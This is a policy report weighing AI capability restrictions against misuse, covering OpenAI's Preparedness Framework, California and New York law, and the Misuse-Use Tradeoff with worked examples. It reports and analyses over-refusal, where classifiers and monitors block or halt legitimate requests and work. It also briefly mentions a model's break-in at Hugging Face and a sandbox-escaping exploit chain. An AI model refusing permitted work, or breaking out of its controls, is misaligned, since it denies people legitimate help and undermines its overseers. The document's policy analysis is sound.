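# The cost of restricting AI capabilities that millions use: persuasive writing and coding

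## Why everyday misuse falls outside AI danger thresholds

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write prose and computer code on request. Both abilities are dual-use, meaning they serve legitimate and harmful purposes alike. For example, a user might ask for a short, friendly email urging customers to log in before an offer runs out. A shop could send that email as marketing, while a thief could send the same words with a link to a fake login page, which would be phishing. Another user might paste in two hundred lines of code and ask where the security flaw is. The programmer who wrote the code needs the answer to fix it, and an attacker needs the same answer to break into the website that runs it.

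Everyday misuse is the deliberate use of AI for common wrongs that each do limited harm, such as phishing and small break-ins. Millions of these wrongs together can still do a great deal of damage, which this report calls volume harm. Catastrophic misuse is the deliberate use of AI for a single act or campaign that could kill many people or do damage on a national scale, such as an attack with a biological weapon. AI developers have designed their strongest safeguards to prevent catastrophic misuse, and they use capability thresholds to decide when to apply them.

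### How a capability threshold works

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a model's developer must add safeguards or hold back release. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* contains an early official version of the idea. It advised companies to set risk thresholds in advance, commit to particular mitigations at each one, and be prepared to pause if the mitigations were not in place. Several developers have since written similar policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the model evaluation organisation METR, compares them. Their shared features include a plan for halting development and a commitment to test models at full strength.

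OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, bases each danger threshold in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) on a threat model, an account of how a particular ability could lead to a particular severe harm. In one threat model for biology and chemistry, terrorists with only basic technical training get enough help from an AI model to make a known weapon. An AI model therefore reaches the threshold when it gives such novices meaningful help beyond what the tools of 2021 offered.

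OpenAI's biological evaluations cover five stages of making a weapon, from the first idea to release, and include practical tasks such as troubleshooting laboratory work. The company decides in advance which scores would indicate that a model has crossed the threshold. It tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, to learn what a determined attacker could extract. If the scores are inconclusive, experts can carry out slower studies. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and recommends what to do.

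OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing a model at the "High" level, which significantly increases existing routes to severe harm. For a model at the "Critical" level, which opens a new kind of route, it must also have adequate safeguards during development. OpenAI set these obligations itself, and its leadership makes the final decision. The framework also lets the company relax its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model with weaker ones, provided that OpenAI announces the change, judges that it does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and stays more protective than the competitor.

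The procedure had its most serious test so far in the summer of 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI disclosed in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in a forthcoming model called Astra. Further tests removed most of the doubt that Astra had reached that level. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model scored 100% on a benchmark of turning known software flaws into working attacks. In expert-led trials, it also built a chain of attacks that escaped a well-defended browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. In tests with jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model past its refusals), Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September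 but at first limited its most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

### Five criteria, and a wave of small frauds

Only some dangerous abilities get a threshold. OpenAI currently tracks three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to speed up AI research. To be added, an ability must create a risk that is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. The deciding criterion is severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI says that it deliberately set the bar this high so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety measures deal with many lesser harms.

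In a hypothetical wave of small frauds, criminals use a chatbot to write phishing emails, and each successful email costs its victim $1,000.

A risk is plausible if one can trace a causal path from frontier AI (the most capable models of the day) to severe harm. In everyday misuse, it is easy to trace how a chatbot contributes to harming a victim. Whether that harm is severe depends on how many victims there are, so plausibility is not really the difficulty.

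The measurability criterion is harder for everyday misuse to meet. OpenAI asks for tests that closely track the potential for severe harm. Researchers can measure how persuasive a scam email is, but the score would track losses only loosely, because losses also depend on how many emails criminals send, how many the spam filters catch and how many payments banks stop.

No single fraud comes near OpenAI's severity threshold of "hundreds of billions" of dollars. The definition doesn't require a single event and sets no time limit, so its wording allows many frauds to be added together. But it would take 200 million successful frauds at $1,000 each to reach $200 billion, about the lowest sum that "hundreds of billions" could mean.

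A harm is net new if the same kind of person could not have caused it at the same scale and cost with the tools available around 2021. An individual phishing fraud is not net new, because phishing is much older than that. The wave of phishing as a whole might be, if AI made it far larger or far cheaper than anything criminals could manage before. Whether AI has done so is an empirical question.

Everyday misuse most clearly fails the requirement that the harm be instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI defines this as severe harm that people feel as soon as it occurs, or that no feasible measure could remedy. Losses from fraud accumulate across a country over months, which gives banks time to block transfers, email providers time to adjust their filters and police time to make arrests. The criterion applies to the severe harm as a whole, so fraud does not meet it even though a pensioner who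 loses her savings may well find her own loss sudden and permanent.

The fraud wave fairly clearly fails one criterion, and it could meet the severity and novelty criteria only at an extraordinary scale. OpenAI reached a similar conclusion about persuasion in general and removed it from the framework in 2025.

The request about code is more complicated, because cybersecurity does have thresholds. A model reaches the High threshold when it can automate entire attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate finding and exploiting flaws that matter in real operations. Spotting a common mistake in a small website's code is far below that, although OpenAI's stated reasons for the threshold do mention the volume of ordinary attacks. Yet once a model crosses the threshold, the resulting safeguards also affect people with modest requests. The technology news site eWeek reported in *GPT-6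 Astra* that the standard release of Astra will not write a proof-of-concept exploit, a small program that shows a flaw is real. Security professionals routinely write such programs. A programmer can therefore meet a restriction that exists because of catastrophic misuse, although no such restriction applies to someone writing a phishing email.

OpenAI's framework does not oblige the company to delay a model because it writes excellent phishing emails, but this does not mean that OpenAI permits fraud. Its *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra, reports that Astra handles requests to commit fraud more safely than its predecessor did.

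### Which version applies

The five criteria come from version 2 of the framework, dated 15 April 2025. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would change the framework. It was responding to the preliminary findings about Astra and to a break-in by another unreleased OpenAI model at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) called the change a rewrite, and *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company thinks the framework no longer fits the systems it is building.

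The August announcement came with no new text, and two weeks later OpenAI assessed Astra against the Critical threshold as worded in version 2. On 28 September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still working on a framework to codify its safety practices for training. So version 2 appears to remain in force in early December 2026. The August announcement dealt with monitoring, alignment (making models behave as intended) and security, mostly during training, and did not mention the five criteria.

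### The single incident in state law

California and New York laws both define catastrophic risk. Their thresholds are far lower than OpenAI's threshold for severe harm, but they also include a condition that OpenAI's definition lacks.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, counts a foreseeable and material risk as catastrophic if a frontier model would play a significant part in killing or seriously injuring over 50 people, or in causing losses above $1 billion, with all of the harm "arising from a single incident" (law firm Orrick, *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2025). New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, now has almost the same wording, as the lawyers Pozza, Scott and White also note.

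The current New York text, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026), further requires that the incident involve the model in one of three kinds of conduct:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
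- evading the control of its developer or user.

An analysis of SB 53 for the California State Assembly, written before the bill passed, sets out the same three.

If a wave of frauds cost ten million people $200 each, the total would be $2 billion, twice the statutory figure. But if each fraud counts as a separate incident, the largest is a $200 loss, however many victims there are. The law also covers theft by false pretence, which is fraud, only where the model acts without meaningful human supervision. A swindler who asks a chatbot for an email, reads it and sends it is supervising. New York also excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose model of the kind that powers chatbots), and this may well cover much of what a phisher would ask for.

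It is less certain whether the law covers large-scale fraud by an AI agent, a model that carries out long tasks by itself. Suppose an agent steals $2,000 from each of a million people by fraud, without human oversight. The thefts would total $2 billion, but New York's law does not define "single incident", so it is unclear whether they would count as one incident or a million. If courts treated the agent's whole campaign as one incident, the law would cover at least some harm that adds up across many small thefts.

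OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets a financial threshold at least 200 times higher than the states', yet its definition of severe harm would allow small losses to be added together. They are excluded mainly because a separate criterion requires harm to be instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI now works with both standards. In May 2026 it published the *Frontier Governance Framework* for legal compliance, which adopts the statutory figures and the phrase "single incident", though its risk categories also touch on manipulation and the scaling of attacks. The accompanying announcement (OpenAI, 2026) describes the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of the company's approach to the most serious risks.

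The state definitions mainly affect what developers must disclose. According to Orrick, SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, and to explain how they respond to critical safety incidents. It does not specify which abilities they must restrict. On 17 November, Moses (2026) observed in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that no California law sets a substantive safety standard that a frontier model must meet before release. That may change, as the governor's office announced next steps on mandatory standards a day later (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

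### The forms a restriction can take

A restriction is any measure that blocks, weakens or sets conditions on access to a capability. A developer may withhold a model altogether, but it usually has milder options. OpenAI sorts its safeguards against malicious users by which of three claims they would support: these users cannot get the dangerous help from the model, monitors will catch them before they do too much harm, or the people with access are trustworthy. The forms below include most of OpenAI's examples, plus fallback, which its list omits.

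| Restriction | How it works | What a legitimate user loses |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the ability in training | The developer filters topics out of the training data or trains the model to forget them | The ability itself, for every purpose |
| Refusing requests | The model declines, or a safety classifier (a smaller automated system that reads requests and answers) blocks the exchange | The answer, when a harmless request resembles a harmful one |
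| Fallback | The system passes a flagged request to a less capable model | Quality, since the weaker model may do the job badly |
| Verified access | The developer lifts some limits for users who prove their identity, profession or purpose | Time and privacy, or the ability itself for those who lack the proof |
| Rate limits | The developer caps how much each account can request | Speed on large jobs |
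| Monitoring with account bans | Automated systems and human reviewers look for misuse, and the developer closes offending accounts | Privacy, and the whole account if the reviewers make a mistake |

The refusal of a legitimate request because it resembles a harmful one is known as over-refusal.

In practice, developers combine these forms. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse forbidden cyber requests from everyone and a wider range of requests from accounts the company considers higher-risk. It planned to give more defenders, beyond the first testers, access to the advanced abilities through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Classifiers also monitor the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task partway through. OpenAI warned customers that these checks would sometimes slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including work with no apparent connection to cybersecurity. When the system that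 monitors the model for unauthorised actions pauses a task in ChatGPT, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but when a business is using the model through its own software, the task stops.

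## Weighing the uses lost against the misuse prevented

A safeguard that interrupts an honest programmer may still be worth having if it stops enough harm. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposed a way to weigh the harm prevented against the uses lost in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*. They observe that nearly all attempts to stop bad uses of AI also hinder good ones, and they call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. Anderljung, Hazell and von Knebel (2025) keep the idea in a later version for the journal *AI & Society*.

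Their method multiplies two ratios. The Value Ratio compares the harm that misuses do with the good that legitimate uses do:

Value Ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use)

At a ratio of 1, the harm equals the benefit. Both include effects on other people. If academics lose access to advanced models, for example, everyone loses some of the scrutiny those academics would have provided. Preventing misuse can also have wider benefits. Anderljung and Hazell cite an estimate that people would receive 300 times as much spam if firms did not invest in filtering it, which would make email less useful to everybody.

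The Targetedness Ratio compares what a restriction does to misuse with what it does to legitimate use:

Targetedness Ratio = (share of misuses caught ÷ share of uses caught) × (average effect on a caught misuse ÷ average effect on a caught use)

The first half of this ratio measures how well a safety classifier separates misuse from honest use. A classifier that flags 80% of phishing requests and 2% of honest ones scores 40 (80 divided by 2). The second half depends on what happens after a request is flagged. An honest user may lose the whole task if the model refuses, but only some quality if a weaker model answers instead.

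The 2023 paper defines the Targetedness Ratio inconsistently. Its equation divides the percentage fall in harm by the percentage fall in use value, but its prose gives the inverse. A restriction that cut harm by 80% and use value by 2% would score 40 by the equation and 0.025 by the prose. Anderljung and Hazell treat a high ratio as desirable, so they must have meant the equation, which is the version to use.

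### The break-even point

The case for a restriction gets stronger as the product of the two ratios increases. Simple algebra gives how large the product must be to justify one.

Suppose people make U legitimate uses of a capability, each worth v, and M misuses, each doing harm h. A restriction catches a share t of the misuses and a share f of the legitimate uses (the false-positive rate). It prevents a share b of the harm from each misuse it catches and removes a share a of the value from each legitimate use it catches.

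The harm prevented is M × h × t × b, and the value lost is U × v × f × a. The restriction pays when the harm prevented is greater than the value lost. Dividing one by the other gives the condition:

(M/U) × (h/v) × (t/f) × (b/a) > 1

The first two factors make up the Value Ratio and the last two make up the Targetedness Ratio, so a safeguard breaks even when the product of the two ratios is 1. In practice the product must be somewhat higher, because a safeguard also costs money to run and may intrude on users' privacy.

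When misuse is rare, M/U is practically the same as the base rate, the share of all requests that are misuse.

### Two invented cases

This example applies the condition to invented numbers. Suppose a classifier screens requests to a chatbot for phishing. One request in 10,000 is misuse and does $50 of harm on average, while a legitimate request is worth $1 to the person who makes it. The classifier catches 80% of the misuses and blocks 2% of the legitimate requests. For simplicity, suppose also that a blocked phisher gives up and a blocked legitimate user gets nothing, so a and b are both 1.

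The Value Ratio is then 0.005, so the capability does 200 times as much good as harm. The Targetedness Ratio is 40. Their product is 0.2, so the restriction costs five times as much as the harm it prevents. About 100 in a million requests are misuses. The classifier stops 80 of them, which prevents $4,000 of harm. It also blocks about 20,000 legitimate requests, or 250 for each misuse stopped, and these are worth $20,000 in total.

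Honest requests outnumber misuses by about 10,000 to one, so a classifier that lets 98% of honest requests through still blocks a large number of them, and only one in 251 of the requests it blocks is phishing.

Catching more of the phishing would not help much. If the classifier caught every misuse but still blocked 2% of legitimate requests, the product would rise only to 0.25. If it instead still caught 80% of misuses but blocked only 0.2% of legitimate requests, the product would be 2 and the restriction would be worthwhile. At that 80% detection rate, the break-even false-positive rate is 0.4%.

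Even when the product is above 1, making the classifier stricter may be a mistake. Suppose the developer tightens the improved classifier so that it catches 85% of misuses and blocks 0.3% of legitimate requests. The product is still above 1, at about 1.4. But for every million requests, the change prevents another $250 of harm and blocks another $1,000 worth of legitimate use.

For a catastrophic case, suppose a classifier screens for requests for help with biological weapons. One request in 100 million is misuse, but its expected harm is $100 million. Expected harm is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability, so this could be a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $100 billion disaster. A legitimate request is worth $10. The classifier catches 90% of misuses and blocks 5% of legitimate requests, and a and b are again 1.

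| Illustrative figures | Everyday misuse | Everyday misuse, fewer false positives | Catastrophic misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 million |
| Expected harm of a misuse | $50 | $50 | $100 million |
| Value of a legitimate request | $1 | $1 | $10 |
| Misuses caught | 80% | 80% | 90% |
| Legitimate requests blocked | 2% | 0.2% | 5% |
| Value Ratio | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.1 |
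| Targetedness Ratio | 40 | 400 | 18 |
| Product | 0.2 | 2 | 1.8 |
| Legitimate requests blocked per misuse stopped | 250 | 25 | 5.6 million |

The restriction on catastrophic misuse is worthwhile even though it is the least accurate of the three and blocks about 5.6 million legitimate requests for each misuse it stops. Those requests are worth about $56 million, while the expected harm prevented is $100 million. Such misuse is 10,000 times rarer than in the everyday case, but the harm is two million times greater.

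This conclusion depends heavily on the estimate of harm. If the disaster were half as likely, the product would fall to 0.9 and the restriction would no longer be worthwhile. Nobody can tell by observation whether a chance is one in a thousand or one in two thousand, and an average also doesn't show how bad the worst outcome would be.

The base rate and the false-positive rate must also describe the same pool of requests. Suppose one request in a thousand is about virology, and the classifier blocks 5% of those requests and no others. It then blocks 0.005% of all requests. Combining the 5% with a base rate for all requests would overstate the number of uses lost a thousandfold.

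### Published figures for the base rate

OpenAI has published figures that come close to a base rate for scams. People send ChatGPT about 15 million messages a month to check whether something is a scam, according to the company's September 2025 newsletter *Scam-Spotting and Stopping*. One of OpenAI's investigators estimated that three people use ChatGPT to protect themselves for every attempt by a scammer to misuse it. Together these figures suggest that scammers try to misuse ChatGPT about 5 million times a month.

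United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* reports total traffic of over 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, or about 75 billion a month. On that basis, roughly one message in 15,000 came from a scammer, not far from the invented figure of one in 10,000.

The true rate is probably higher. OpenAI does not define an "attempt", and if each one took ten messages, the rate would be one in 1,500. The company has also stated the comparison in different ways, and its *Scam operations* (2025) says people use ChatGPT to identify scams "up to three times more often" than scammers use it for scams, so three is the upper limit. OpenAI can also count only the scammers it recognises. Most of the scammers' interactions it found were simple tasks such as translation, and a request to translate a friendly message looks much the same whoever sends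 it.

The three-to-one comparison is encouraging, but it doesn't measure the Misuse-Use Tradeoff because it leaves out people who write ordinary emails. A filter against phishing would mostly affect them, though it might also affect people checking for scams, since they often paste the suspicious message into the chat.

Other sources give very different rates or none at all. Aharon's *99% of Publicly Shared AI Chats are Safe, New Study Finds* reports that the security company Knostic found no policy violation in 99.06% of the 13,455 conversations it analysed, which leaves a violation in about one conversation in 106. That is about 140 times the rate implied by OpenAI's figures. But Knostic counted every kind of violation, and it counted whole conversations, which can contain many messages. Its sample was also limited to publicly shared chats, and fraudsters would have little reason to share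 theirs.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes many operations in detail in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). It warns that these cases "aren't typical misuse", so they can't be used to estimate how common misuse is.

The base rate of misuse also depends on the kind of request. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) found that programming is a relatively small share of ChatGPT use, so would-be hackers could be a much larger share of the people asking for code than of all users.

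### Published figures for value and harm

The best starting point for valuing a legitimate request is a survey of how much money people would accept to go without AI. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) offered each of about 1,900 American users a random sum between $1 and $500 to give up all AI chatbots for a month. They estimated from the share who accepted at each price that the average user would need $124.50. The median was about $11.40, so a minority of users account for most of the value.

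ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in mid-2025, who sent an average of roughly 108 messages each per month. Dividing the survey's figures by 108 gives a mean value of about $1.15 per message and a median of 11 cents. The mean is the right figure to use here because the break-even condition compares total value with total harm.

Still, $1.15 is a rough figure. It combines an American survey about all chatbots with worldwide traffic for one of them. It also averages over everything people do with AI, while a particular block could make someone lose almost nothing or a day's work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also note that 12% of respondents turned down even $500, so the true mean may be higher, and that their estimate leaves out gains to producers.

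The harm of a misuse is harder to estimate. In 2025 the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million, or about $40,000 per complaint (*2025 IC3 Annual Report*, 2026). For AI-related phishing and spoofing alone, the average was about $12,800.

These figures are losses per victim who complained, and they would greatly overstate the harm per request. If each of the 5 million monthly attempts to use ChatGPT for scams did $40,000 of harm, the losses would total $200 billion a month. The FBI recorded about $21 billion in losses from all internet crime in the whole of 2025. Most attempts presumably cheat nobody, and a scammer may make many requests to cheat one person.

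Multiplying the number of misuses by their average harm gives the total harm, and the same calculation for legitimate uses gives their total value. Calculating the Value Ratio therefore requires only these two totals, not the number of requests scammers make or the harm each one does.

Rough estimates of both totals exist for the United States. Brynjolfsson and colleagues put the consumer surplus from AI chatbots, which is their value to users beyond what users pay, at $172 billion a year in early 2026. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* has since put it at $183 billion for July 2026. Dividing the FBI's $893 million by $172 billion gives a Value Ratio of about 0.005, which happens to match the invented everyday case.

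The FBI's total could be much too low. It includes only what victims reported, and the bureau says many victims of investment scams do not realise how far AI may have been involved. At the other extreme, if AI played a part in all $17.7 billion of the online fraud reported in 2025, the Value Ratio would be about 0.1.

The total could also be too high for this purpose. It includes scams with cloned voices and faked videos, which a filter on a chatbot's writing would not stop. Criminals would also have committed some of these frauds without AI, so only the harm AI added counts here.

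The uncertainty in the Value Ratio is large enough to change the answer. For a classifier that catches 80% of misuses, the break-even false-positive rate is about 0.4% at a Value Ratio of 0.005 and about 8% at a Value Ratio of 0.1. A classifier that wrongly blocks 2% of legitimate requests would pass the test only at the higher ratio. One that wrongly blocks 0.2% would pass at both, provided that each blocked misuse prevents the harm.

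### Inputs that nobody has measured

In 2023 Anderljung and Hazell listed empirical estimates of the tradeoff as work for future researchers. Several of the inputs needed for those estimates still seem to be missing.

The share of real misuse that a safeguard catches is hard to measure. Developers can measure how often a model refuses forbidden requests in a test, as OpenAI did with Astra, because they know which requests are forbidden. In ordinary traffic, nobody knows how much misuse goes unnoticed. The false-positive rate is easier to measure, since a tester can submit requests known to be harmless.

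Anderljung and Hazell cite one real pair of rates, though for a different task. In 2023, OpenAI's tool for recognising AI-written text caught 26% of it and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing, a ratio of only 2.9. A phishing filter that performed no better would need a Value Ratio above about 0.35 to be worth using, more than three times the high estimate above.

They expected phishing to be difficult to filter, because a phishing email can read just like a marketing email. They favoured restricting capabilities where the harm is large, other defences are weak and the restriction is well targeted. For phishing, they thought the most effective measures might be those that limit the harm later on, such as using language models to scan incoming messages and flag suspicious ones. They thought some measures by chatbot providers could be useful too, such as logging suspicious requests and investigating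 users who make them repeatedly. Looking for repeated requests could help a great deal if the classifier's errors were random. If it flagged 2% of honest requests and 80% of phishing requests, an honest user would have an eight-in-a-million chance of being flagged three times in a row, and a phisher about an even chance. But the errors are unlikely to be random, because someone who writes marketing emails for a living may set off the classifier every day for the same reason. How well repeated flags separate the two groups therefore needs to be measured on real accounts.

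The base rate and the harm of catastrophic misuse are both guesses. If nobody has yet used a chatbot to cause a catastrophe, there are no past cases to average.

The most important unknown for everyday misuse may be b, the share of the harm that a block removes. A phisher whom one chatbot refuses can write the email himself, reword the request or try another chatbot. In the favourable everyday case above, with a product of 2, the restriction does more harm than good if blocked phishers still do more than half the harm they would have done without it. An honest user can also reword a request or go elsewhere, which lowers a and reduces the loss from the restriction. To measure either share, researchers would have to track what people do after a refusal.

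## The case for different instruments

If a chatbot refuses to help a phisher, he can try another one. It may be easier to stop him later, when his email reaches a spam filter or his victim's payment reaches a bank. On one view, developers should therefore restrict capabilities only where misuse would be catastrophic, and leave everyday misuse to usage policies, the police and liability law. OpenAI made a change of this sort in April 2025, when it removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework.

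### The removal of persuasion

Under the earlier version of its framework, which it labelled a beta, OpenAI graded four categories of risk from low to critical: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. It had also said that it would not release a model above medium risk, according to Goldman and Kahn's Fortune article *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025). Under that rule, OpenAI might have had to withhold a model because it was too persuasive.

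OpenAI gave two reasons for removing persuasion from the framework. The framework deals only with risks that meet its definition of severe harm, and OpenAI judged that persuasion did not fit the criteria, though it did not go through them one by one. It also thought many of the problems with AI persuasion need society-wide solutions.

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* offered three measures in place of a threshold. The Model Spec, the company's document on how its models should behave, would cover persuasion. Usage policies would restrict the use of OpenAI's tools for political campaigning and lobbying. Investigators would continue to look for misuse, including covert influence operations. OpenAI also cited its work on C2PA, a technical standard for recording where content came from, and its support for bills on the same subject in Florida and California.

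These measures mostly concern politics, so the episode is an imperfect precedent for phishing. But it does show that removing a capability from the framework can end pre-release testing for it. Goldman and Kahn reported that OpenAI would no longer assess models before release for their ability to persuade or manipulate, and would instead look for violations once people were using them.

The quoted experts disagreed about the change. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that fights AI-manipulated media, called it a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch of the Brookings Institution objected that the danger depends on who is being persuaded, and gave children and people under authoritarian governments as examples. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe said it remained to be seen how the new approach would work in politics. An AI safety researcher outside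 OpenAI, who spoke anonymously, thought terms of service were a reasonable tool. He said persuasion is hard to evaluate before release and is a vaguer danger than a biological attack.

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, pointed out that OpenAI had not even made persuasion a Research Category. Research Categories are abilities that do not meet the framework's criteria but that OpenAI still studies as possible sources of severe harm. The anonymous researcher's point about measurement explains why persuasion might lack a threshold, but it is a weaker reason for excluding persuasion from the Research Categories, since OpenAI uses them partly for abilities it cannot yet measure rigorously.

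### When to restrict a capability

Anderljung and Hazell give a general reason to prefer later measures. They divide a misuse into stages: someone obtains the capabilities they need, the misuse reaches its victims, and society responds. Restrictions at the capability stage tend to be blunt because the developer knows little about what will happen next. An email provider or a bank sees more of the context, such as who sent the message or where the money is going. They note that the law mostly works this way too, by finding and punishing crimes after people commit them.

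There are exceptions, such as the treaties on chemical and biological weapons. Anderljung and Hazell name three conditions under which restricting a capability makes sense:

1. Measures at the later stages are insufficient. Their example is nuclear weapons, which are so hard to defend against that governments try to stop them from spreading.
2. The harm is large. It may outweigh the benefits of the capability altogether, as with an app built to undress people in photographs. Or it may be so large in absolute terms that it justifies the expense of designing a precise restriction.
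3. The restriction can be targeted, so that it has little effect on legitimate use.

They apply these conditions to toxins and to spear phishing, which is phishing tailored to a particular victim.

In the toxin case, two researchers in 2021 took MegaSyn, a drug-discovery system that normally penalises toxic molecules, and set it to reward toxicity instead. In a few hours on a 2015 MacBook, it produced over 40,000 toxins, some of which it predicted would be deadlier than known chemical warfare agents such as VX. Anderljung and Hazell argue that later measures would work badly here, because there are too many places to defend and punishment comes after people have died. A restriction could also be fairly precise. A developer could offer the system only through its own servers, block molecules above a set level of toxicity, and approve exceptions for scientists working on antidotes.

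Spear phishing is as hard to distinguish from marketing as other phishing is, and a determined criminal could retrain a model to write it. Measures applied after the message is written are more promising. A mail filter can check whether the sender's address imitates one in the recipient's contact list, without having to detect whether an AI wrote the message.

The contrast is less sharp than it appears. MegaSyn's makers built it from public data and software, so a capable attacker could build another. Anderljung and Hazell accept this, but still think it is worthwhile to reduce the number of people who could do harm. They also think controls on chemical suppliers probably matter more than controls on the AI. They cite Jeh Johnson, a former US Secretary of Homeland Security, who said the most devastating cyberattacks often begin with simple spear phishing. The same request can therefore lead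 to a stolen password or to a national emergency, so a developer who sorts requests by subject will sometimes classify a dangerous one as everyday.

### Shavell's four determinants

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) compared rules that constrain people before harm occurs with liability that makes them pay afterwards. He argued that which works better depends on four things: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the injurer might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. He concluded that liability suits ordinary private wrongs, while serious hazards to health or the environment call for direct constraints. A capability restriction acts in advance, like a regulation, even when a company imposes it voluntarily.

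The available knowledge favours dealing with scams in court afterwards and with mass-casualty attacks through rules made in advance. A court hearing a fraud case needs to establish what happened to one victim, while someone writing a rule in advance has to guess which of billions of harmless-looking messages will end in fraud. With weapons, the authorities may know more than anyone else. OpenAI says it cannot fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, and a chemist who asks an innocent question may not realise that the answer would also help a poisoner.

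The ability to pay and the chance of escaping a lawsuit work together, and Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, shows how. Someone facing liability chooses a level of precaution x to minimise

x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

where x is measured by its cost, p(x) is the probability of causing harm, q is the probability of a lawsuit if harm occurs, h is the size of the harm, and y is the injurer's assets. The term min(h, y) means the smaller of the two, because nobody can pay more than he has. The injurer therefore behaves as if the harm were only q × min(h, y).

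Suppose a scam costs its victim $1,000, and the scammer, who has $5,000, has a 1% chance of having to pay for it. His expected payment is $10, or 1% of the harm. Now suppose an attacker who has $100,000 does $10 billion of damage and is certain to lose a lawsuit. He would pay $100,000, or 0.001% of the harm. Better policing could raise the scammer's expected payment to as much as $1,000, but nothing could raise the attacker's above $100,000. Economists call someone in the attacker's position judgment-proof. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a study of frontier AI, cites strong evidence from environmental law that the problem is real.

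But Shavell was writing about accidents, and scammers do harm on purpose. This scammer has a 1% chance of being caught and otherwise keeps the $1,000, so an expected payment of $10 will not deter him. The punishment would have to be as bad for him as losing about $100,000, which is more than he owns. That is why fraud needs criminal law as well as lawsuits. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005), a later survey, notes that the threat of prison can influence people who have few assets to lose. That threat would do little to stop an attacker who expects to die.

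Running costs support the case for different instruments less well. Liability costs money only when harm occurs, which Shavell regards as a significant advantage when harm is unlikely. *Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts* makes the same point about very rare events. Judged on running costs alone, liability would suit rare attacks but not scams, because lawsuits by millions of victims would be very expensive, as Shavell says of pollution that harms millions of people. But low running costs don't help if the attacker cannot pay, and for scams there are cheaper ways to shift the loss than individual lawsuits.

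One alternative to restricting AI capabilities is to put the loss on a business that can prevent it. Under the US Fair Credit Billing Act, a cardholder can dispute unauthorised charges above $50, and Anderljung and Hazell observe that this gives financial institutions a reason to invest in security. These institutions see the transactions and can pay, and victims can find them.

AI developers can pay for ordinary frauds too, but making them liable could bring back over-refusal. A company that had to compensate the victim of every scam written with its chatbot would probably refuse to write many more innocent emails. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, argue more generally that when courts make errors, unpredictable lawsuits discourage useful activity. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) goes further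 and proposes to protect participating developers from tort claims (private lawsuits for harm) over what their users do, while leaving their duties under statute in place.

In Shavell's model, a regulator who cannot tell people apart must also apply one standard to all of them, so low-risk people have to take too many precautions. The more people differ in the risk they pose, the better liability works compared with regulation. Almost everyone who asks a chatbot for help with an email poses no risk of fraud, which is a strong reason not to restrict them all. Weak enforcement against scammers is a reason for restrictions, and the model alone can't settle which reason matters more. People who ask about dangerous biology also differ enormously in risk, but the threat of paying damages is so close to useless there that rules set in advance work better.

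### Rare disasters and averages

These comparisons use average harm. At one point in his survey, Shavell justifies using averages by assuming that accidents are independent and that the population is large. Frauds roughly fit these assumptions, but a pandemic does not because it affects everyone at once.

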